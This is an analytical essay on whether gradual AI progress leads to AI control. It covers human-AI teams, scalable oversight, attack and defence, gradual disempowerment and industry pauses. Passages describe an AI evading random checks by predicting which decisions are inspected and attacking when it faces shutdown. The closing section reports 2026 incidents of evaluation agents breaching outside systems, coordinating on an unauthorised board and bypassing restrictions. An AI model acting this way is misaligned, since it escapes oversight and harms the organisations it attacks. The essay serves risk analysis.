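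The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote in *New Paper* (2013) that iterated selection might be the only way to amplify human intelligence, apart from emulating whole brains on computers, that could substantially change how the arrival of AI turns out. It wasn't sure this would be an improvement, because more intelligent people might build advanced AI sooner.

A reader of Grace's guide applied Good's argument about ultraintelligent machines to people, arguing that an ultraintelligent person could improve people further and that ordinary people would be left behind. The argument is about as good for people as for machines, but each round of improvement takes as long as a childhood, while AI companies can train a successor in months. Even if enhanced people had strong returns to self-improvement, a gradual takeoff lasting ten years would end before they completed their first round.

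### Brain implants

Implants avoid this delay because they work in adults, but so far they restore lost abilities. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, said in January 2026 that 21 people had enrolled in its trials, in which people with severe paralysis control computers by thinking about movement. Willett and colleagues (2023) used implants to decode the attempted speech of a woman with motor neurone disease at 62 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation, and about one word in four was wrong. These results are impressive for someone who can't speak, but they give a healthy person no reason to replace a keyboard with an implant.

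According to *SRG 4*, Bostrom argues against relying on implants because surgery has serious risks, our eyes, ears and hands are already hard to improve on, and the brain probably has bottlenecks elsewhere. Zheng and Meister estimate that people process about 10 bits a second, which supports the last point. The senses already deliver far more information than that, so a faster connection would add information the brain can't use.

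*BCIs and the ecosystem of modular minds* makes the opposite case. It predicts a slow takeoff in which AI systems multiply and compete with people, and concludes that people will eventually have to merge with AI to survive. It argues that brains and artificial neural networks represent concepts in similar ways, so a fairly simple translator could connect them and let people download skills. On this account, the main obstacle is how much data an implant can read and write, and the technology seems feasible "within a few decades".

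Researchers have built translators between the internal representations of different AI models, so the idea of translating between a brain and an AI isn't absurd. But those researchers could read every number in both models, while Neuralink's implant has about a thousand electrodes to record from a brain with roughly 86 billion neurons.

One reader of the essay also doubted that living neurons could change their connections fast enough to download a skill, so the skill would have to stay in the artificial part. Another pointed out that AI systems might think 20 to 100 times as fast as people, in which case a delay of a few decades would be far too long. If both are right, a person with an excellent implant would be much like a person with an excellent AI assistant, except that the person and the implant could exchange messages more easily.

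### When a pair beats its better member

Working with AI requires no surgery and no new generation of people, so the question is how much the person contributes. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reported differences as Hedges' g, which is measured in standard deviations.

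On average, people with AI did much better than people without it (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, was better alone (g = −0.23). The pair beat both the person and the AI when the person was the better of the two (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. They illustrate this with two tasks that other researchers had given to the same pool of participants:

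| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

In the bird task, the AI made 27 errors per hundred cases, and people must have corrected at least 17 of them. In the hotel task, people changed more of the AI's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

A simple model shows what happens as the AI improves. Let a be the AI's accuracy, h the share of its errors that the person corrects, and f the share of its right answers that the person replaces with wrong ones. Then

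accuracy of the pair = a + h·(1 − a) − f·a

Suppose the person is a good judge, who corrects half of the AI's errors and spoils only 5% of its right answers:

| AI alone | Errors corrected per 100 cases | Right answers spoiled per 100 cases | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 13.5 | 3.7 | 83% |
| 90% | 5.0 | 4.5 | 90.5% |
| 95% | 2.5 | 4.8 | 93% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 5.0 | 94.6% |

The person's judgment is equally good throughout, but it does more harm than good once the AI is right more than about 91% of the time, because there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers to overrule by mistake. At 99%, a person who still caught half the errors would help only if they overruled fewer than about one in 200 of the right answers. People can respond by overruling the AI less often, but someone who never overrules it adds nothing.

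Most of these experiments predate widespread use of chatbots, and about 85% of the results came from tasks where people chose between fixed options. In tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, human-AI pairs did slightly better than the better of the two working alone (g = 0.19), although the difference could be due to chance. The review also had to leave out tasks that a person and an AI can do only together.

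Experiments with language models have found similar problems. Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Those who could consult GPT-4 scored 76%, against 74% for those with only the usual reference materials. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. In a study by Bean and colleagues with 1,298 members of the public, language models alone named a relevant medical condition in about 95% of the test scenarios. People using the same models did so in less than 35%, no better than people without them. Users often left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from the model's answer.

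The models in these studies date from 2023 and 2024. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details, and users may have learned to ask better questions. These changes would bring people closer to the level of the AI they use, but not above it.

A person and an AI can avoid some of these losses by dividing up the work in advance. Only three of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed did this, which is too few to show whether it helps. In principle, the person can then add something even if the AI is better at everything. If the AI completes 100 tasks a day and the person completes one more, the team completes 101. But if the AI later completes 10,000 a day, the person's one task adds only 0.01 per cent, so the team still does better than the AI alone, but by too little to matter.

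### How chess teams changed

Vaccaro and colleagues compared different tasks, so their results don't show how a human-AI team changes as the AI improves. The history of chess shows this, because people have played in teams with computers since the 1990s.

In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), former world chess champion Garry Kasparov describes an early computer-assisted match, which he played against Veselin Topalov in 1998. Both players could consult a computer during the game, which prevented tactical blunders and left them free to concentrate on strategy. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3. Much of his advantage had been in calculating tactics, which the computers now did for both players.

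In 2005, a website held a tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Teams of strong players with ordinary computers beat even the most powerful chess machine in the event. But two American amateurs with three computers won the tournament, beating grandmasters who also had computers. The amateurs were skilled at directing their programs to examine the right positions deeply enough, and managing the machines in this way had replaced understanding chess as the most valuable human contribution.

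Programs have since become so much stronger that human players have little left to manage. The nearest thing to team chess today is correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may use any program. Players still choose which openings to aim for and which lines to analyse for longer, but nearly all games at the highest level end in draws.

The draws make it hard to tell how much the players still contribute. With perfect play, chess is probably a draw, so two nearly perfect teams will draw whether or not their human members do anything useful. Scientific research and business have no such limit, so people might contribute there for longer. But chess was a favourable case in other respects, since the players were highly motivated, knew the game well and could see the result of every decision. Even so, amateurs could once win by managing programs well, and within about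 two decades it had become hard to see what the human added.

Some people expect the same period to last longer for AI in general. A reader of Mennen's essay on risk without an intelligence explosion suggested that if AI systems can't rapidly build better ones, people and AI working together could compete with AI alone for a significant time. This seems right if AI improves slowly or unevenly, because people would still be better at some parts of the work. The suggestion is much less convincing for a gradual takeoff that ends with AI far better than people at everything.

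### Whether access to AI makes the gap harmless

A more ambitious argument for optimism starts from the premise that people will fall behind. People don't worry that a calculator is better at arithmetic than they are, because they can use it. If everyone can use the most capable AI, the comparison that matters is between AI systems and people who have them.

One reader of Grace's guide argued that a team of people with better and better AI has no upper limit to its intelligence, and could be a way to keep AI development under control. Another replied that most of the team's intelligence would then come from the AI. The reply is correct, but it doesn't by itself refute the argument, because people may not care where the intelligence comes from as long as it works for them. For the AI to work for them, it has to be available, they have to judge its advice well enough, and its aims have to suit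 them.

Companies can withhold their best systems, as OpenAI did with the model that wrote its 722 mathematical manuscripts. A wait of a few months for each new model matters little at first, but if the wait stays the same while progress speeds up, customers fall further behind the best system, as do rivals who copy it. Competition might shorten the wait, and concern about misuse might lengthen it. People who rely on AI they don't own can also lose access to it at any time, perhaps after their unaided skills have declined.

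People can easily judge advice when they can check the result, as with a formal proof or a program that either runs or crashes. The capability gap makes other advice harder to judge. A patient can tell whether a doctor's explanation of a sprained ankle makes sense, but most patients couldn't compare two treatments for a rare cancer, so they rely on the doctor's record or on a second doctor.

People could also get second opinions from AI. Khan and colleagues (2024) asked human judges questions about stories they hadn't read. The judges were right 60% of the time without help, and 88% of the time when two copies of a language model argued for opposite answers and quoted the story. This is encouraging because the judges knew much less than the debaters. But the judges could have understood the stories if they had read them, so the result is weaker evidence for cases where a judge couldn't follow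 the arguments.

*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) tested weaker AI models as overseers of stronger ones in several games and found that they succeeded less often as the capability gap widened. At a gap of 400 Elo points, the weaker model succeeded in about 52% of debates but in only about 10% of attempts to find a hidden flaw in code. A chain of overseers, each slightly more capable than the last, might do better than a single weak one, although one failure could make the whole chain unreliable.

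The condition about aims is different because a more capable system doesn't necessarily have worse aims, and developers might even become better at giving AI the aims they intend. But mistakes in those aims do more harm as systems become more capable. Mennen argues that a less powerful AI is less able to exploit any difference between the goals it was given and the goals its developers intended. If a weak AI investment adviser gives slightly more weight to its maker's fees than to its client's savings, the client may notice some odd recommendations. A far more capable adviser could find recommendations that look excellent to the client but still serve the maker.

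This problem affects implants too. One reader of *BCIs and the ecosystem of modular minds* asked why a brain wired to an AI would control it any better than a person at a keyboard, since influence can pass in both directions. Another wondered how anyone could keep their agency when the attached mind made better decisions 90% of the time.

The optimists' strongest point is that control has never required equal ability. Company owners usually can't do the work of the engineers, lawyers and accountants they employ, but they can still choose the company's goals and replace its staff. The essay on merging with AI suggests that people could similarly keep "a monopoly on agency" by building very capable systems that have no goals of their own. It also warns that such systems are fairly easy and cheap to turn into agents, so people would have to keep preventing others from doing it.

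People also don't have to check everything. Suppose a supervisor can examine 480 of an AI system's decisions a day, chosen at random. If 1% of the decisions are bad, the supervisor has a more than 99% chance of seeing at least one that day, whether the system makes ten thousand decisions or ten billion. Random checks can therefore keep up with any increase in the number of decisions, provided the supervisor can recognise a bad one. They are much worse at catching rare disasters. If one decision in 100,000 is bad, the chance of seeing one in a day is about 0.5%, and a system able to predict which decisions would be checked could avoid being caught at all.

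AI assistance could preserve human control long after people have fallen behind in capability, especially if the AI systems are honest and people can compare several independent ones. Company owners keep control over experts who know more than they do, but partly because they can hire other experts of similar ability, take dishonest ones to court, and count on no employee being vastly more capable than everyone else combined. An owner whose only competent advisers were AI systems with the same hidden fault would have none of these protections.

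## Whether a wider gap gives control

A company's owners can control engineers who know far more than they do, so being more capable is not the same as being in charge. The argument about growth explains how one system might become ten or a thousand times as capable as others by some measure, but not how the others would lose control. Writers describe two ways this could happen. An AI might use its abilities to overpower people, or people might gradually hand over control because AI does their work better.

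### Attack and defence

In his 2016 post on gaining a decisive strategic advantage without a hard takeoff, Sotala suggests that the size of the overall gap may be irrelevant. To dominate humanity, an AI needs some offensive ability that exceeds humanity's ability to defend against it. People who assume a hard takeoff can skip this comparison, because an AI vastly superior in every respect would win any contest. Under a gradual takeoff, we have to compare attack and defence separately for each kind of attack. An AI could be dangerous if it had one such offensive ability, even if it were unremarkable at most other things.

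An AI might not need a large edge to gain control. Sotala cites the security writer Bruce Schneier, who says that attackers usually benefit from new technology before defenders do, and that defenders have to stop every attack, while attackers need only one to succeed. Schneier adds that society still mostly wins, because attackers can't do enough damage to bring it down. It is unclear whether that will remain true as technology improves.

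Sometimes the attacker has to succeed every time. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper about races between states to build superintelligence, points out that an AI would give its owner a decisive military advantage only if it stopped nuclear powers from credibly threatening retaliation. Suppose a country has 500 warheads, and an attacker has a 99% chance of stopping each one, independently of the others. The chance of stopping them all is about 0.7%. It rises to 61% if the chance of stopping each warhead is 99.9%, and to 95% if it is 99.99%. An attacker could therefore be overwhelmingly superior by ordinary standards and still not dare to attack. The assumption of independence matters a lot, because a fault shared by all the warheads would make the attacker's task much easier.

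An AI that destroyed human civilisation while it relied on power stations run by people would soon stop working. Sotala concludes that it would need to be able to rebuild as well as attack. As long as the AI and its opponents depend on the same economy, indiscriminate damage hurts both. One reader replied that this shared dependence will protect people less as they automate their infrastructure, because AI will then be able to manage without them more easily and will also have more to attack.

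An AI's goals affect how much ability it needs. An AI designed to make living people happy would have to avoid killing them, so it might need subtler methods than an AI indifferent to them. An AI in immediate danger of being shut down might attack even if it wasn't sure it could rebuild.

An AI could also do enormous harm without taking over. Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018) introduces the term *major strategic advantage* for a level of technological and other advantages sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to society. An AI that acted too early might kill hundreds of millions of people and still fail to take over. It might also have a more modest aim than world domination, such as protecting itself from more powerful AIs. The abstract of Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* says that the crucial capabilities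 could emerge anywhere between narrow AI and superintelligence. This is a good reason to worry that AI only slightly ahead of people will cause disasters, but not that it will gain lasting control.

### Taking power before building better AI

According to Mennen, an AI must be far enough ahead of people at building AI before it can start an intelligence explosion, and far enough ahead at gaining power before it can dominate them. It could reach either point first. He offers only what he calls a plausibility argument for the ability to dominate coming first. An AI with moderately superhuman abilities might find a weakness that people would never think of, or might be better at some other kind of engineering than at programming AI. It might also decline to build a more capable successor if it couldn't ensure that the successor shared its goals.

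Mennen wrote in 2017 that AIs could not yet program AIs well, so the task might turn out to be exceptionally hard for them. But it now looks like one of the tasks they are learning earliest, since by Anthropic's count Claude already led about a quarter of the company's AI research in August 2026. The point about successors is still reasonable, though it applies only to an AI that has goals of its own and cares whether those goals survive.

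If power did come first, the AI would exceed people by a smaller margin, and its attempts to take over would be more likely to fail. Mennen therefore thinks containment would be more useful in this case than after an intelligence explosion, when he considers it pretty much hopeless. One reader added that the AI would face people using narrow AI to plan their strategy, and would need considerably superhuman abilities to beat them.

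Slower progress would make each attempt more likely to fail, but it would also give more AIs time to acquire an advantage over people, which partly offsets that benefit. If 20 AIs each made one independent attempt with a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 64%. People would presumably react to the first failure and make later attempts harder. Much of the safety in Mennen's scenario depends on that reaction, which requires people to notice and survive the first failure.

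### Many weaker agents against one stronger one

The common view predicts that weaker rivals will unite against a frontrunner. Suppose that the leader is ten times as capable as each of 20 rivals and that abilities add up. Together the rivals are twice as capable as the leader, so they can lose up to half their combined ability to disagreement and poor coordination before they fall behind. If the leader later becomes 1,000 times as capable as each of them, their combined ability is only 2% of the leader's. A coalition can therefore be a good defence early in a takeoff and useless later, even if nobody leaves it.

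Many abilities don't add up across people, as Grace illustrates in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) with mathematics problems graded by difficulty. If several people can solve problems at level nine but nobody can solve one at level ten, society as a whole can't solve a level-ten problem either. An AI that can solve one is ahead of everyone combined, though only slightly better than the best mathematician.

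Grace thinks most achievements take more than one person's intelligence. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even though the famously brilliant John von Neumann worked on it. She argues that we shouldn't expect an AI somewhat smarter than one person to make better weapons than a hundred thousand people can. This is a fair objection to scenarios involving a single brilliant AI, but a company with enough computers could run a hundred thousand copies of its AI. Grace acknowledges that the total amount of AI labour matters, as does how much of it goes towards gaining power, and says the basic argument for AI risk doesn't address either.

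Rivals also don't have to match the leader to stop it. *Against racing to AGI* notes that a country that expects to be left behind might resort to sabotage or even missile strikes. The leader's AI might be far better at research than its rivals' AI, but it would still depend on data centers and a power supply that rivals could attack. The threat of such attacks makes dominance harder to achieve and the attempt more dangerous for everyone.

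### Specialisation and trade

A more capable system may gain more from cooperating with weaker agents than from fighting them. The economic argument for this is *comparative advantage*, which means that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose an AI and a person can each spend an hour designing machine parts or inspecting them:

| | Designs an hour | Inspections an hour |
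|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 50 |
| Person | 1 | 5 |

The AI could make two designs in the time it spends on one inspection. If it gives the person one design for each inspection they do, it ends up with one more design than if it had done the inspection itself. The person does five inspections in an hour and gets five designs, instead of the one they could have made alone.

The example shows that trading is better than having nothing to do with each other, but not that it is better than taking what the other side has. The AI gains five designs from an hour of the person's work, which is 5% of what it can design in an hour. If it becomes 100 times as fast at both tasks and the price stays the same, the gain is still five designs, but that is now 0.05% of an hour's output. At some point the land and energy that support the person would be worth more to the AI than the person's work. The gains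 from trade would then no longer protect the person, though law or force might.

Grace makes a different argument, based on trade. Most of what people can do today comes from knowledge and technology they share with everyone else, which they get access to by selling their work. A household has no reason to build up its own private stock of technology, and she sees no reason for a moderately superhuman AI to do so either. The AI's work would be sold, mostly to other people's benefit, and its owners would get the money.

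If she is right, AI systems would gain little power for themselves while their owners gained a lot. But developers don't always sell the results of AI work. Unlike a household, the developer of the best AI can also use it to work on building the next one.

### Intelligence and success among people

Differences in intelligence between people have a surprisingly small effect on their power. Grace cites a rough estimate that people with an IQ of 130 earn $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people with an average IQ. Elected politicians are only slightly more intelligent than average, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major political force.

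Grace doubts that people are too similar for differences between them to reveal much about whether a wider gap gives control. In chess, the best and worst players are about 2,000 Elo points apart, which by the usual formula gives the stronger player odds of about 100,000 to one. Yet chess champions don't have power over other people, so a huge gap in one skill doesn't bring general power.

But being unbeatable at breaking into computer systems might help someone take over a country, even though being unbeatable at chess is little use for that. The people in the comparison also have roughly fixed abilities, can't copy themselves, and live among others of similar ability under laws that protect the less intelligent. The comparison is good evidence that a small, stable gap doesn't lead to domination, but much weaker evidence about what happens when a gap keeps widening.

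Grace also asks why intelligence should eventually outweigh an advantage in money, allies or legal rights. It might not, if the side with more resources can use them to keep its lead. Suppose people start with 99% of the world's resources and AI systems with 1%. If people's resources grow by 5% a year and the AI systems' by 20%, the AI systems catch up in about 34 years. If the AI systems' resources double every year instead, they catch up in about seven. So a large initial advantage could outlast a fairly short takeoff. It could not outlast a long one in which AI systems kept most of what they earned, although at present they can't legally own anything.

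### Capability without power

The distinction between capability and power is central to *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, but their knowledge and tools let them change the climate, which their ancestors couldn't do.

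Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably increase indefinitely. They divide the feared loss of control into two steps. First, AI systems become more powerful as they become more capable, and then people lose control of them. Those who worry about superintelligence tend to think the first step can't be prevented, so they try to make sure powerful AI has good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent capable AI from becoming powerful.

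Their methods come mostly from ordinary engineering. Developers can give each system access only to what its task requires, monitor it, make its actions reversible, and install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety threshold. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that many of these limits lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them just by improving its own design. For example, an AI without access to a bank account doesn't gain access by getting better at mathematics.

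An AI system without access to a bank's systems might get it by becoming better at finding faults in the bank's software, or at persuading an employee to help. Capability is different from power, but enough of the right capability could remove the limits that keep an AI system from gaining power. Narayanan and Kapoor think there are few important tasks where AI can far surpass people who have good tools. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

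The blogger Scott Alexander objected that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think they have reached the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human intelligence is special because of people's mastery of tools, including AI, not their biology. They added that vast computation doesn't help with forecasting as it does with chess. The prediction about persuasion is hard to test. Experimenters can ask an AI to talk people into giving a small bonus to charity, but people often do that anyway. It would be unethical to test whether the AI could talk a guard into opening a door that should stay shut.

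Narayanan and Kapoor also expect companies to keep AI under control because unreliable AI is bad for business. In self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo did better than the more aggressive Cruise, which lost its licence. They admit that social media turned out differently, because it is hard to show which harms a product has caused. They explicitly leave out military AI. This is a serious gap in their argument when it is applied to dominance, because an army may have strong reasons to give an AI power quickly and may be unable to wait for proof that it is reliable.

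Their point about defence is a more direct reply to Sotala. Defenders can use AI to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before anyone attacks. Google, for example, has added language models to the tools it uses to test open-source software. This could give defenders the advantage if their AI is about as good as the attacker's. But if the most capable AI is the attacker, or its developer has kept it from everyone else, defenders have to rely on a weaker one.

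### What happened to the chimpanzees

Introductions to AI risk often say that people came to dominate other animals by being more intelligent, and that something more intelligent than people could dominate them in the same way. Human and chimpanzee brains are fairly similar, yet chimpanzees now survive only where people let them. On this view, a modest gap in ability can produce almost total control.

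Grace thinks people became powerful by sharing discoveries and accumulating them over many generations, not through individual intelligence. Elephants are much more intelligent than gnats, but they don't rule gnats. A genius living alone in the Stone Age might spend all day getting a pot of water, while an average person in a modern city can order drinks from across the ocean.

The timing supports her view. Modern humans have existed for about 300,000 years and began farming only about 12,000 years ago. For about 96% of their history, they had roughly the brains they have now without anything like their present control over other species, so intelligence may have been necessary for that control but was far from sufficient.

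The gap between people and chimpanzees widened for thousands of years without any sudden jump in brainpower, because people accumulated knowledge and chimpanzees mostly didn't. This history is therefore a fairly good example of the growth argument. AI systems can already read much of what humanity has written, and Grace's best guess is that they will be better than people at absorbing knowledge and at coordinating. If power comes from shared knowledge, a large population of AI systems might be better placed to gain power than a single brilliant one.

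The comparison with chimpanzees fails in other ways. People design AI systems, supply their electricity, and can examine them, test them and switch them off. Chimpanzees had no such advantages over people. They also had no idea that they were in a contest, while people have been arguing about AI for decades. These advantages matter only if people use them.

Chimpanzees lost their habitat as a side effect of people clearing forests for timber and farmland, not in a war with people for control of the world. This history is a better precedent for losing control through somebody else's economic growth than for a deliberate takeover.

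### Losing control without a single winner

In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), Sotala described a route in which people gradually turn over control to AI as it makes up more of the economy. He noted that an AI that gained power this way might later find a way to gain much more. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues developed the gradual route in detail and argued that it could be catastrophic even if no AI ever tried to seize power.

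"Gradual Disempowerment" gives two reasons why economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do. People deliberately steer them by voting, choosing what to buy, or going on strike. Less obviously, these systems have always needed people to do the work. It argues that if AI does the work instead, both kinds of influence weaken.

In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of economic output, and about 60% of output goes to pay for labour. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because companies need their work. Governments depend on people for taxes, and need soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. States funded by oil revenue can give their citizens less attention, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of states funded by AI profits. Even harmful ideologies have needed enough living people to spread them,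 which limited the damage they could do, but that limit wouldn't apply to an ideology spread by AI systems.

This outcome could arise without anyone wanting it, because a company that insists on human decisions may lose business to one that lets AI decide faster, and a country that insists on them may fall behind its rivals. For a while, people might not be poorer. If the economy grew tenfold while labour's share of output fell from 60% to 6%, total wages would stay the same, but workers' share of the spending that determines what gets produced would fall by nine-tenths. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In the worse case, which they call absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs.

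Trying to fix one part of the problem can make another part worse. A government could tax AI companies and give everyone an income, but people would then depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes.

This route to losing control only requires AI to become good and cheap enough to replace people in most roles. No system has to get ahead of the other AI systems or keep its discoveries secret. Close competition between AI companies, which protects against a single winner, would probably speed up this replacement.

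Petr Jedlička, a philosopher, objects that such scenarios treat people as spectators. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he argues that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes the problem worse, and leave out the conflict and political organisation that usually accompany major technological change. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. A rumour that a bank is about to fail can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Fear of AI could similarly cause upheaval long before AI can replace everyone. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a break in social development caused by such expectations.

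Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and resist. They argue that companies enriched by AI would use their money to influence politics and public opinion, and that governments could use AI to predict and suppress unrest. Jedlička is right that this makes resistance harder but not impossible. But his argument doesn't imply that resistance would succeed. He expects more possible futures than the gradual scenarios allow, and some of them could be worse.

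Norway complicates the comparison with oil states, because it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Perhaps well-established institutions can survive when a government needs its citizens less. But Norway still needs its citizens to work, pay taxes and run the government, so its example doesn't show what would happen if they became unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor regard the erosion of democracy and the concentration of power as extremely serious risks of AI, but think these are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

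### What people can do with the time

A gradual takeoff gives people years to notice a problem, pass laws, stop development or unite against a leader. Mennen expects dangers that don't involve an intelligence explosion to be easier to predict and to deal with at the last minute. Grace describes a slow scenario in which AI supplies only a tiny part of the world's cognitive labour at first, and people have decades to learn how to deal with AI systems that seek power. A five-year takeoff would leave much less time for that.

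Regulation has often worked once harm was obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor point to steamboats, mining and aviation, where companies neglected safety until the law made them pay for it. They also report that American state legislatures considered 700 bills related to AI in 2024, so governments are not ignoring the subject. They worry that if companies adopted AI in important roles very quickly, regulators might be unable to act in time, although they had seen no such rapid adoption when they wrote in 2025.

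Whether a country should pause depends partly on what its rivals do. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models this choice and finds that pausing can be a country's best response if the risk of catastrophe is high enough for a given capability gap. The paper uses a risk of 15%. In a much simpler calculation, a country that races has an 85% chance of winning something valuable and a 15% chance of catastrophe, and if both countries pause, neither gains or loses anything. If its rival has paused, the country should pause too if it considers catastrophe more than about 5.7 times as bad as winning is good. If its rival is racing, pausing removes only part of the risk and may let the rival win.

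The pauses that AI companies tried in 2026 are the best evidence so far of how developers respond to warnings. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI says the attack began on 11 July and that it concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. External limits on the agents had failed, even though these systems were far short of superintelligence. The agents had also formed something like a coalition, the kind of alliance people usually hope to form against AI.

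OpenAI then stopped some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, for two weeks. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations during evaluations, wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering tool use by its most capable models. The Press Trust of India linked the pause to an agent that had got round an internet restriction during training, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites. Reuters later reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

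So companies do sometimes stop, even when it costs them money and the damage has been limited, but the completed pauses lasted only weeks. If software doubles in quality every four and a half months, a developer that stops completely for two weeks gives up about a 7% improvement. Stopping for a year would give up much more, since Gan estimates that a follower six months behind could catch up in that time. Semafor reported in February that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. A small gap between companies makes it harder for one to dominate, but it also gives each a reason not to stop alone.

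All of these pauses followed incidents or test results that engineers could identify and try to fix. Gradual disempowerment might never produce either. For example, a company that replaces its last human manager with a better AI has had no accident for its engineers to fix.
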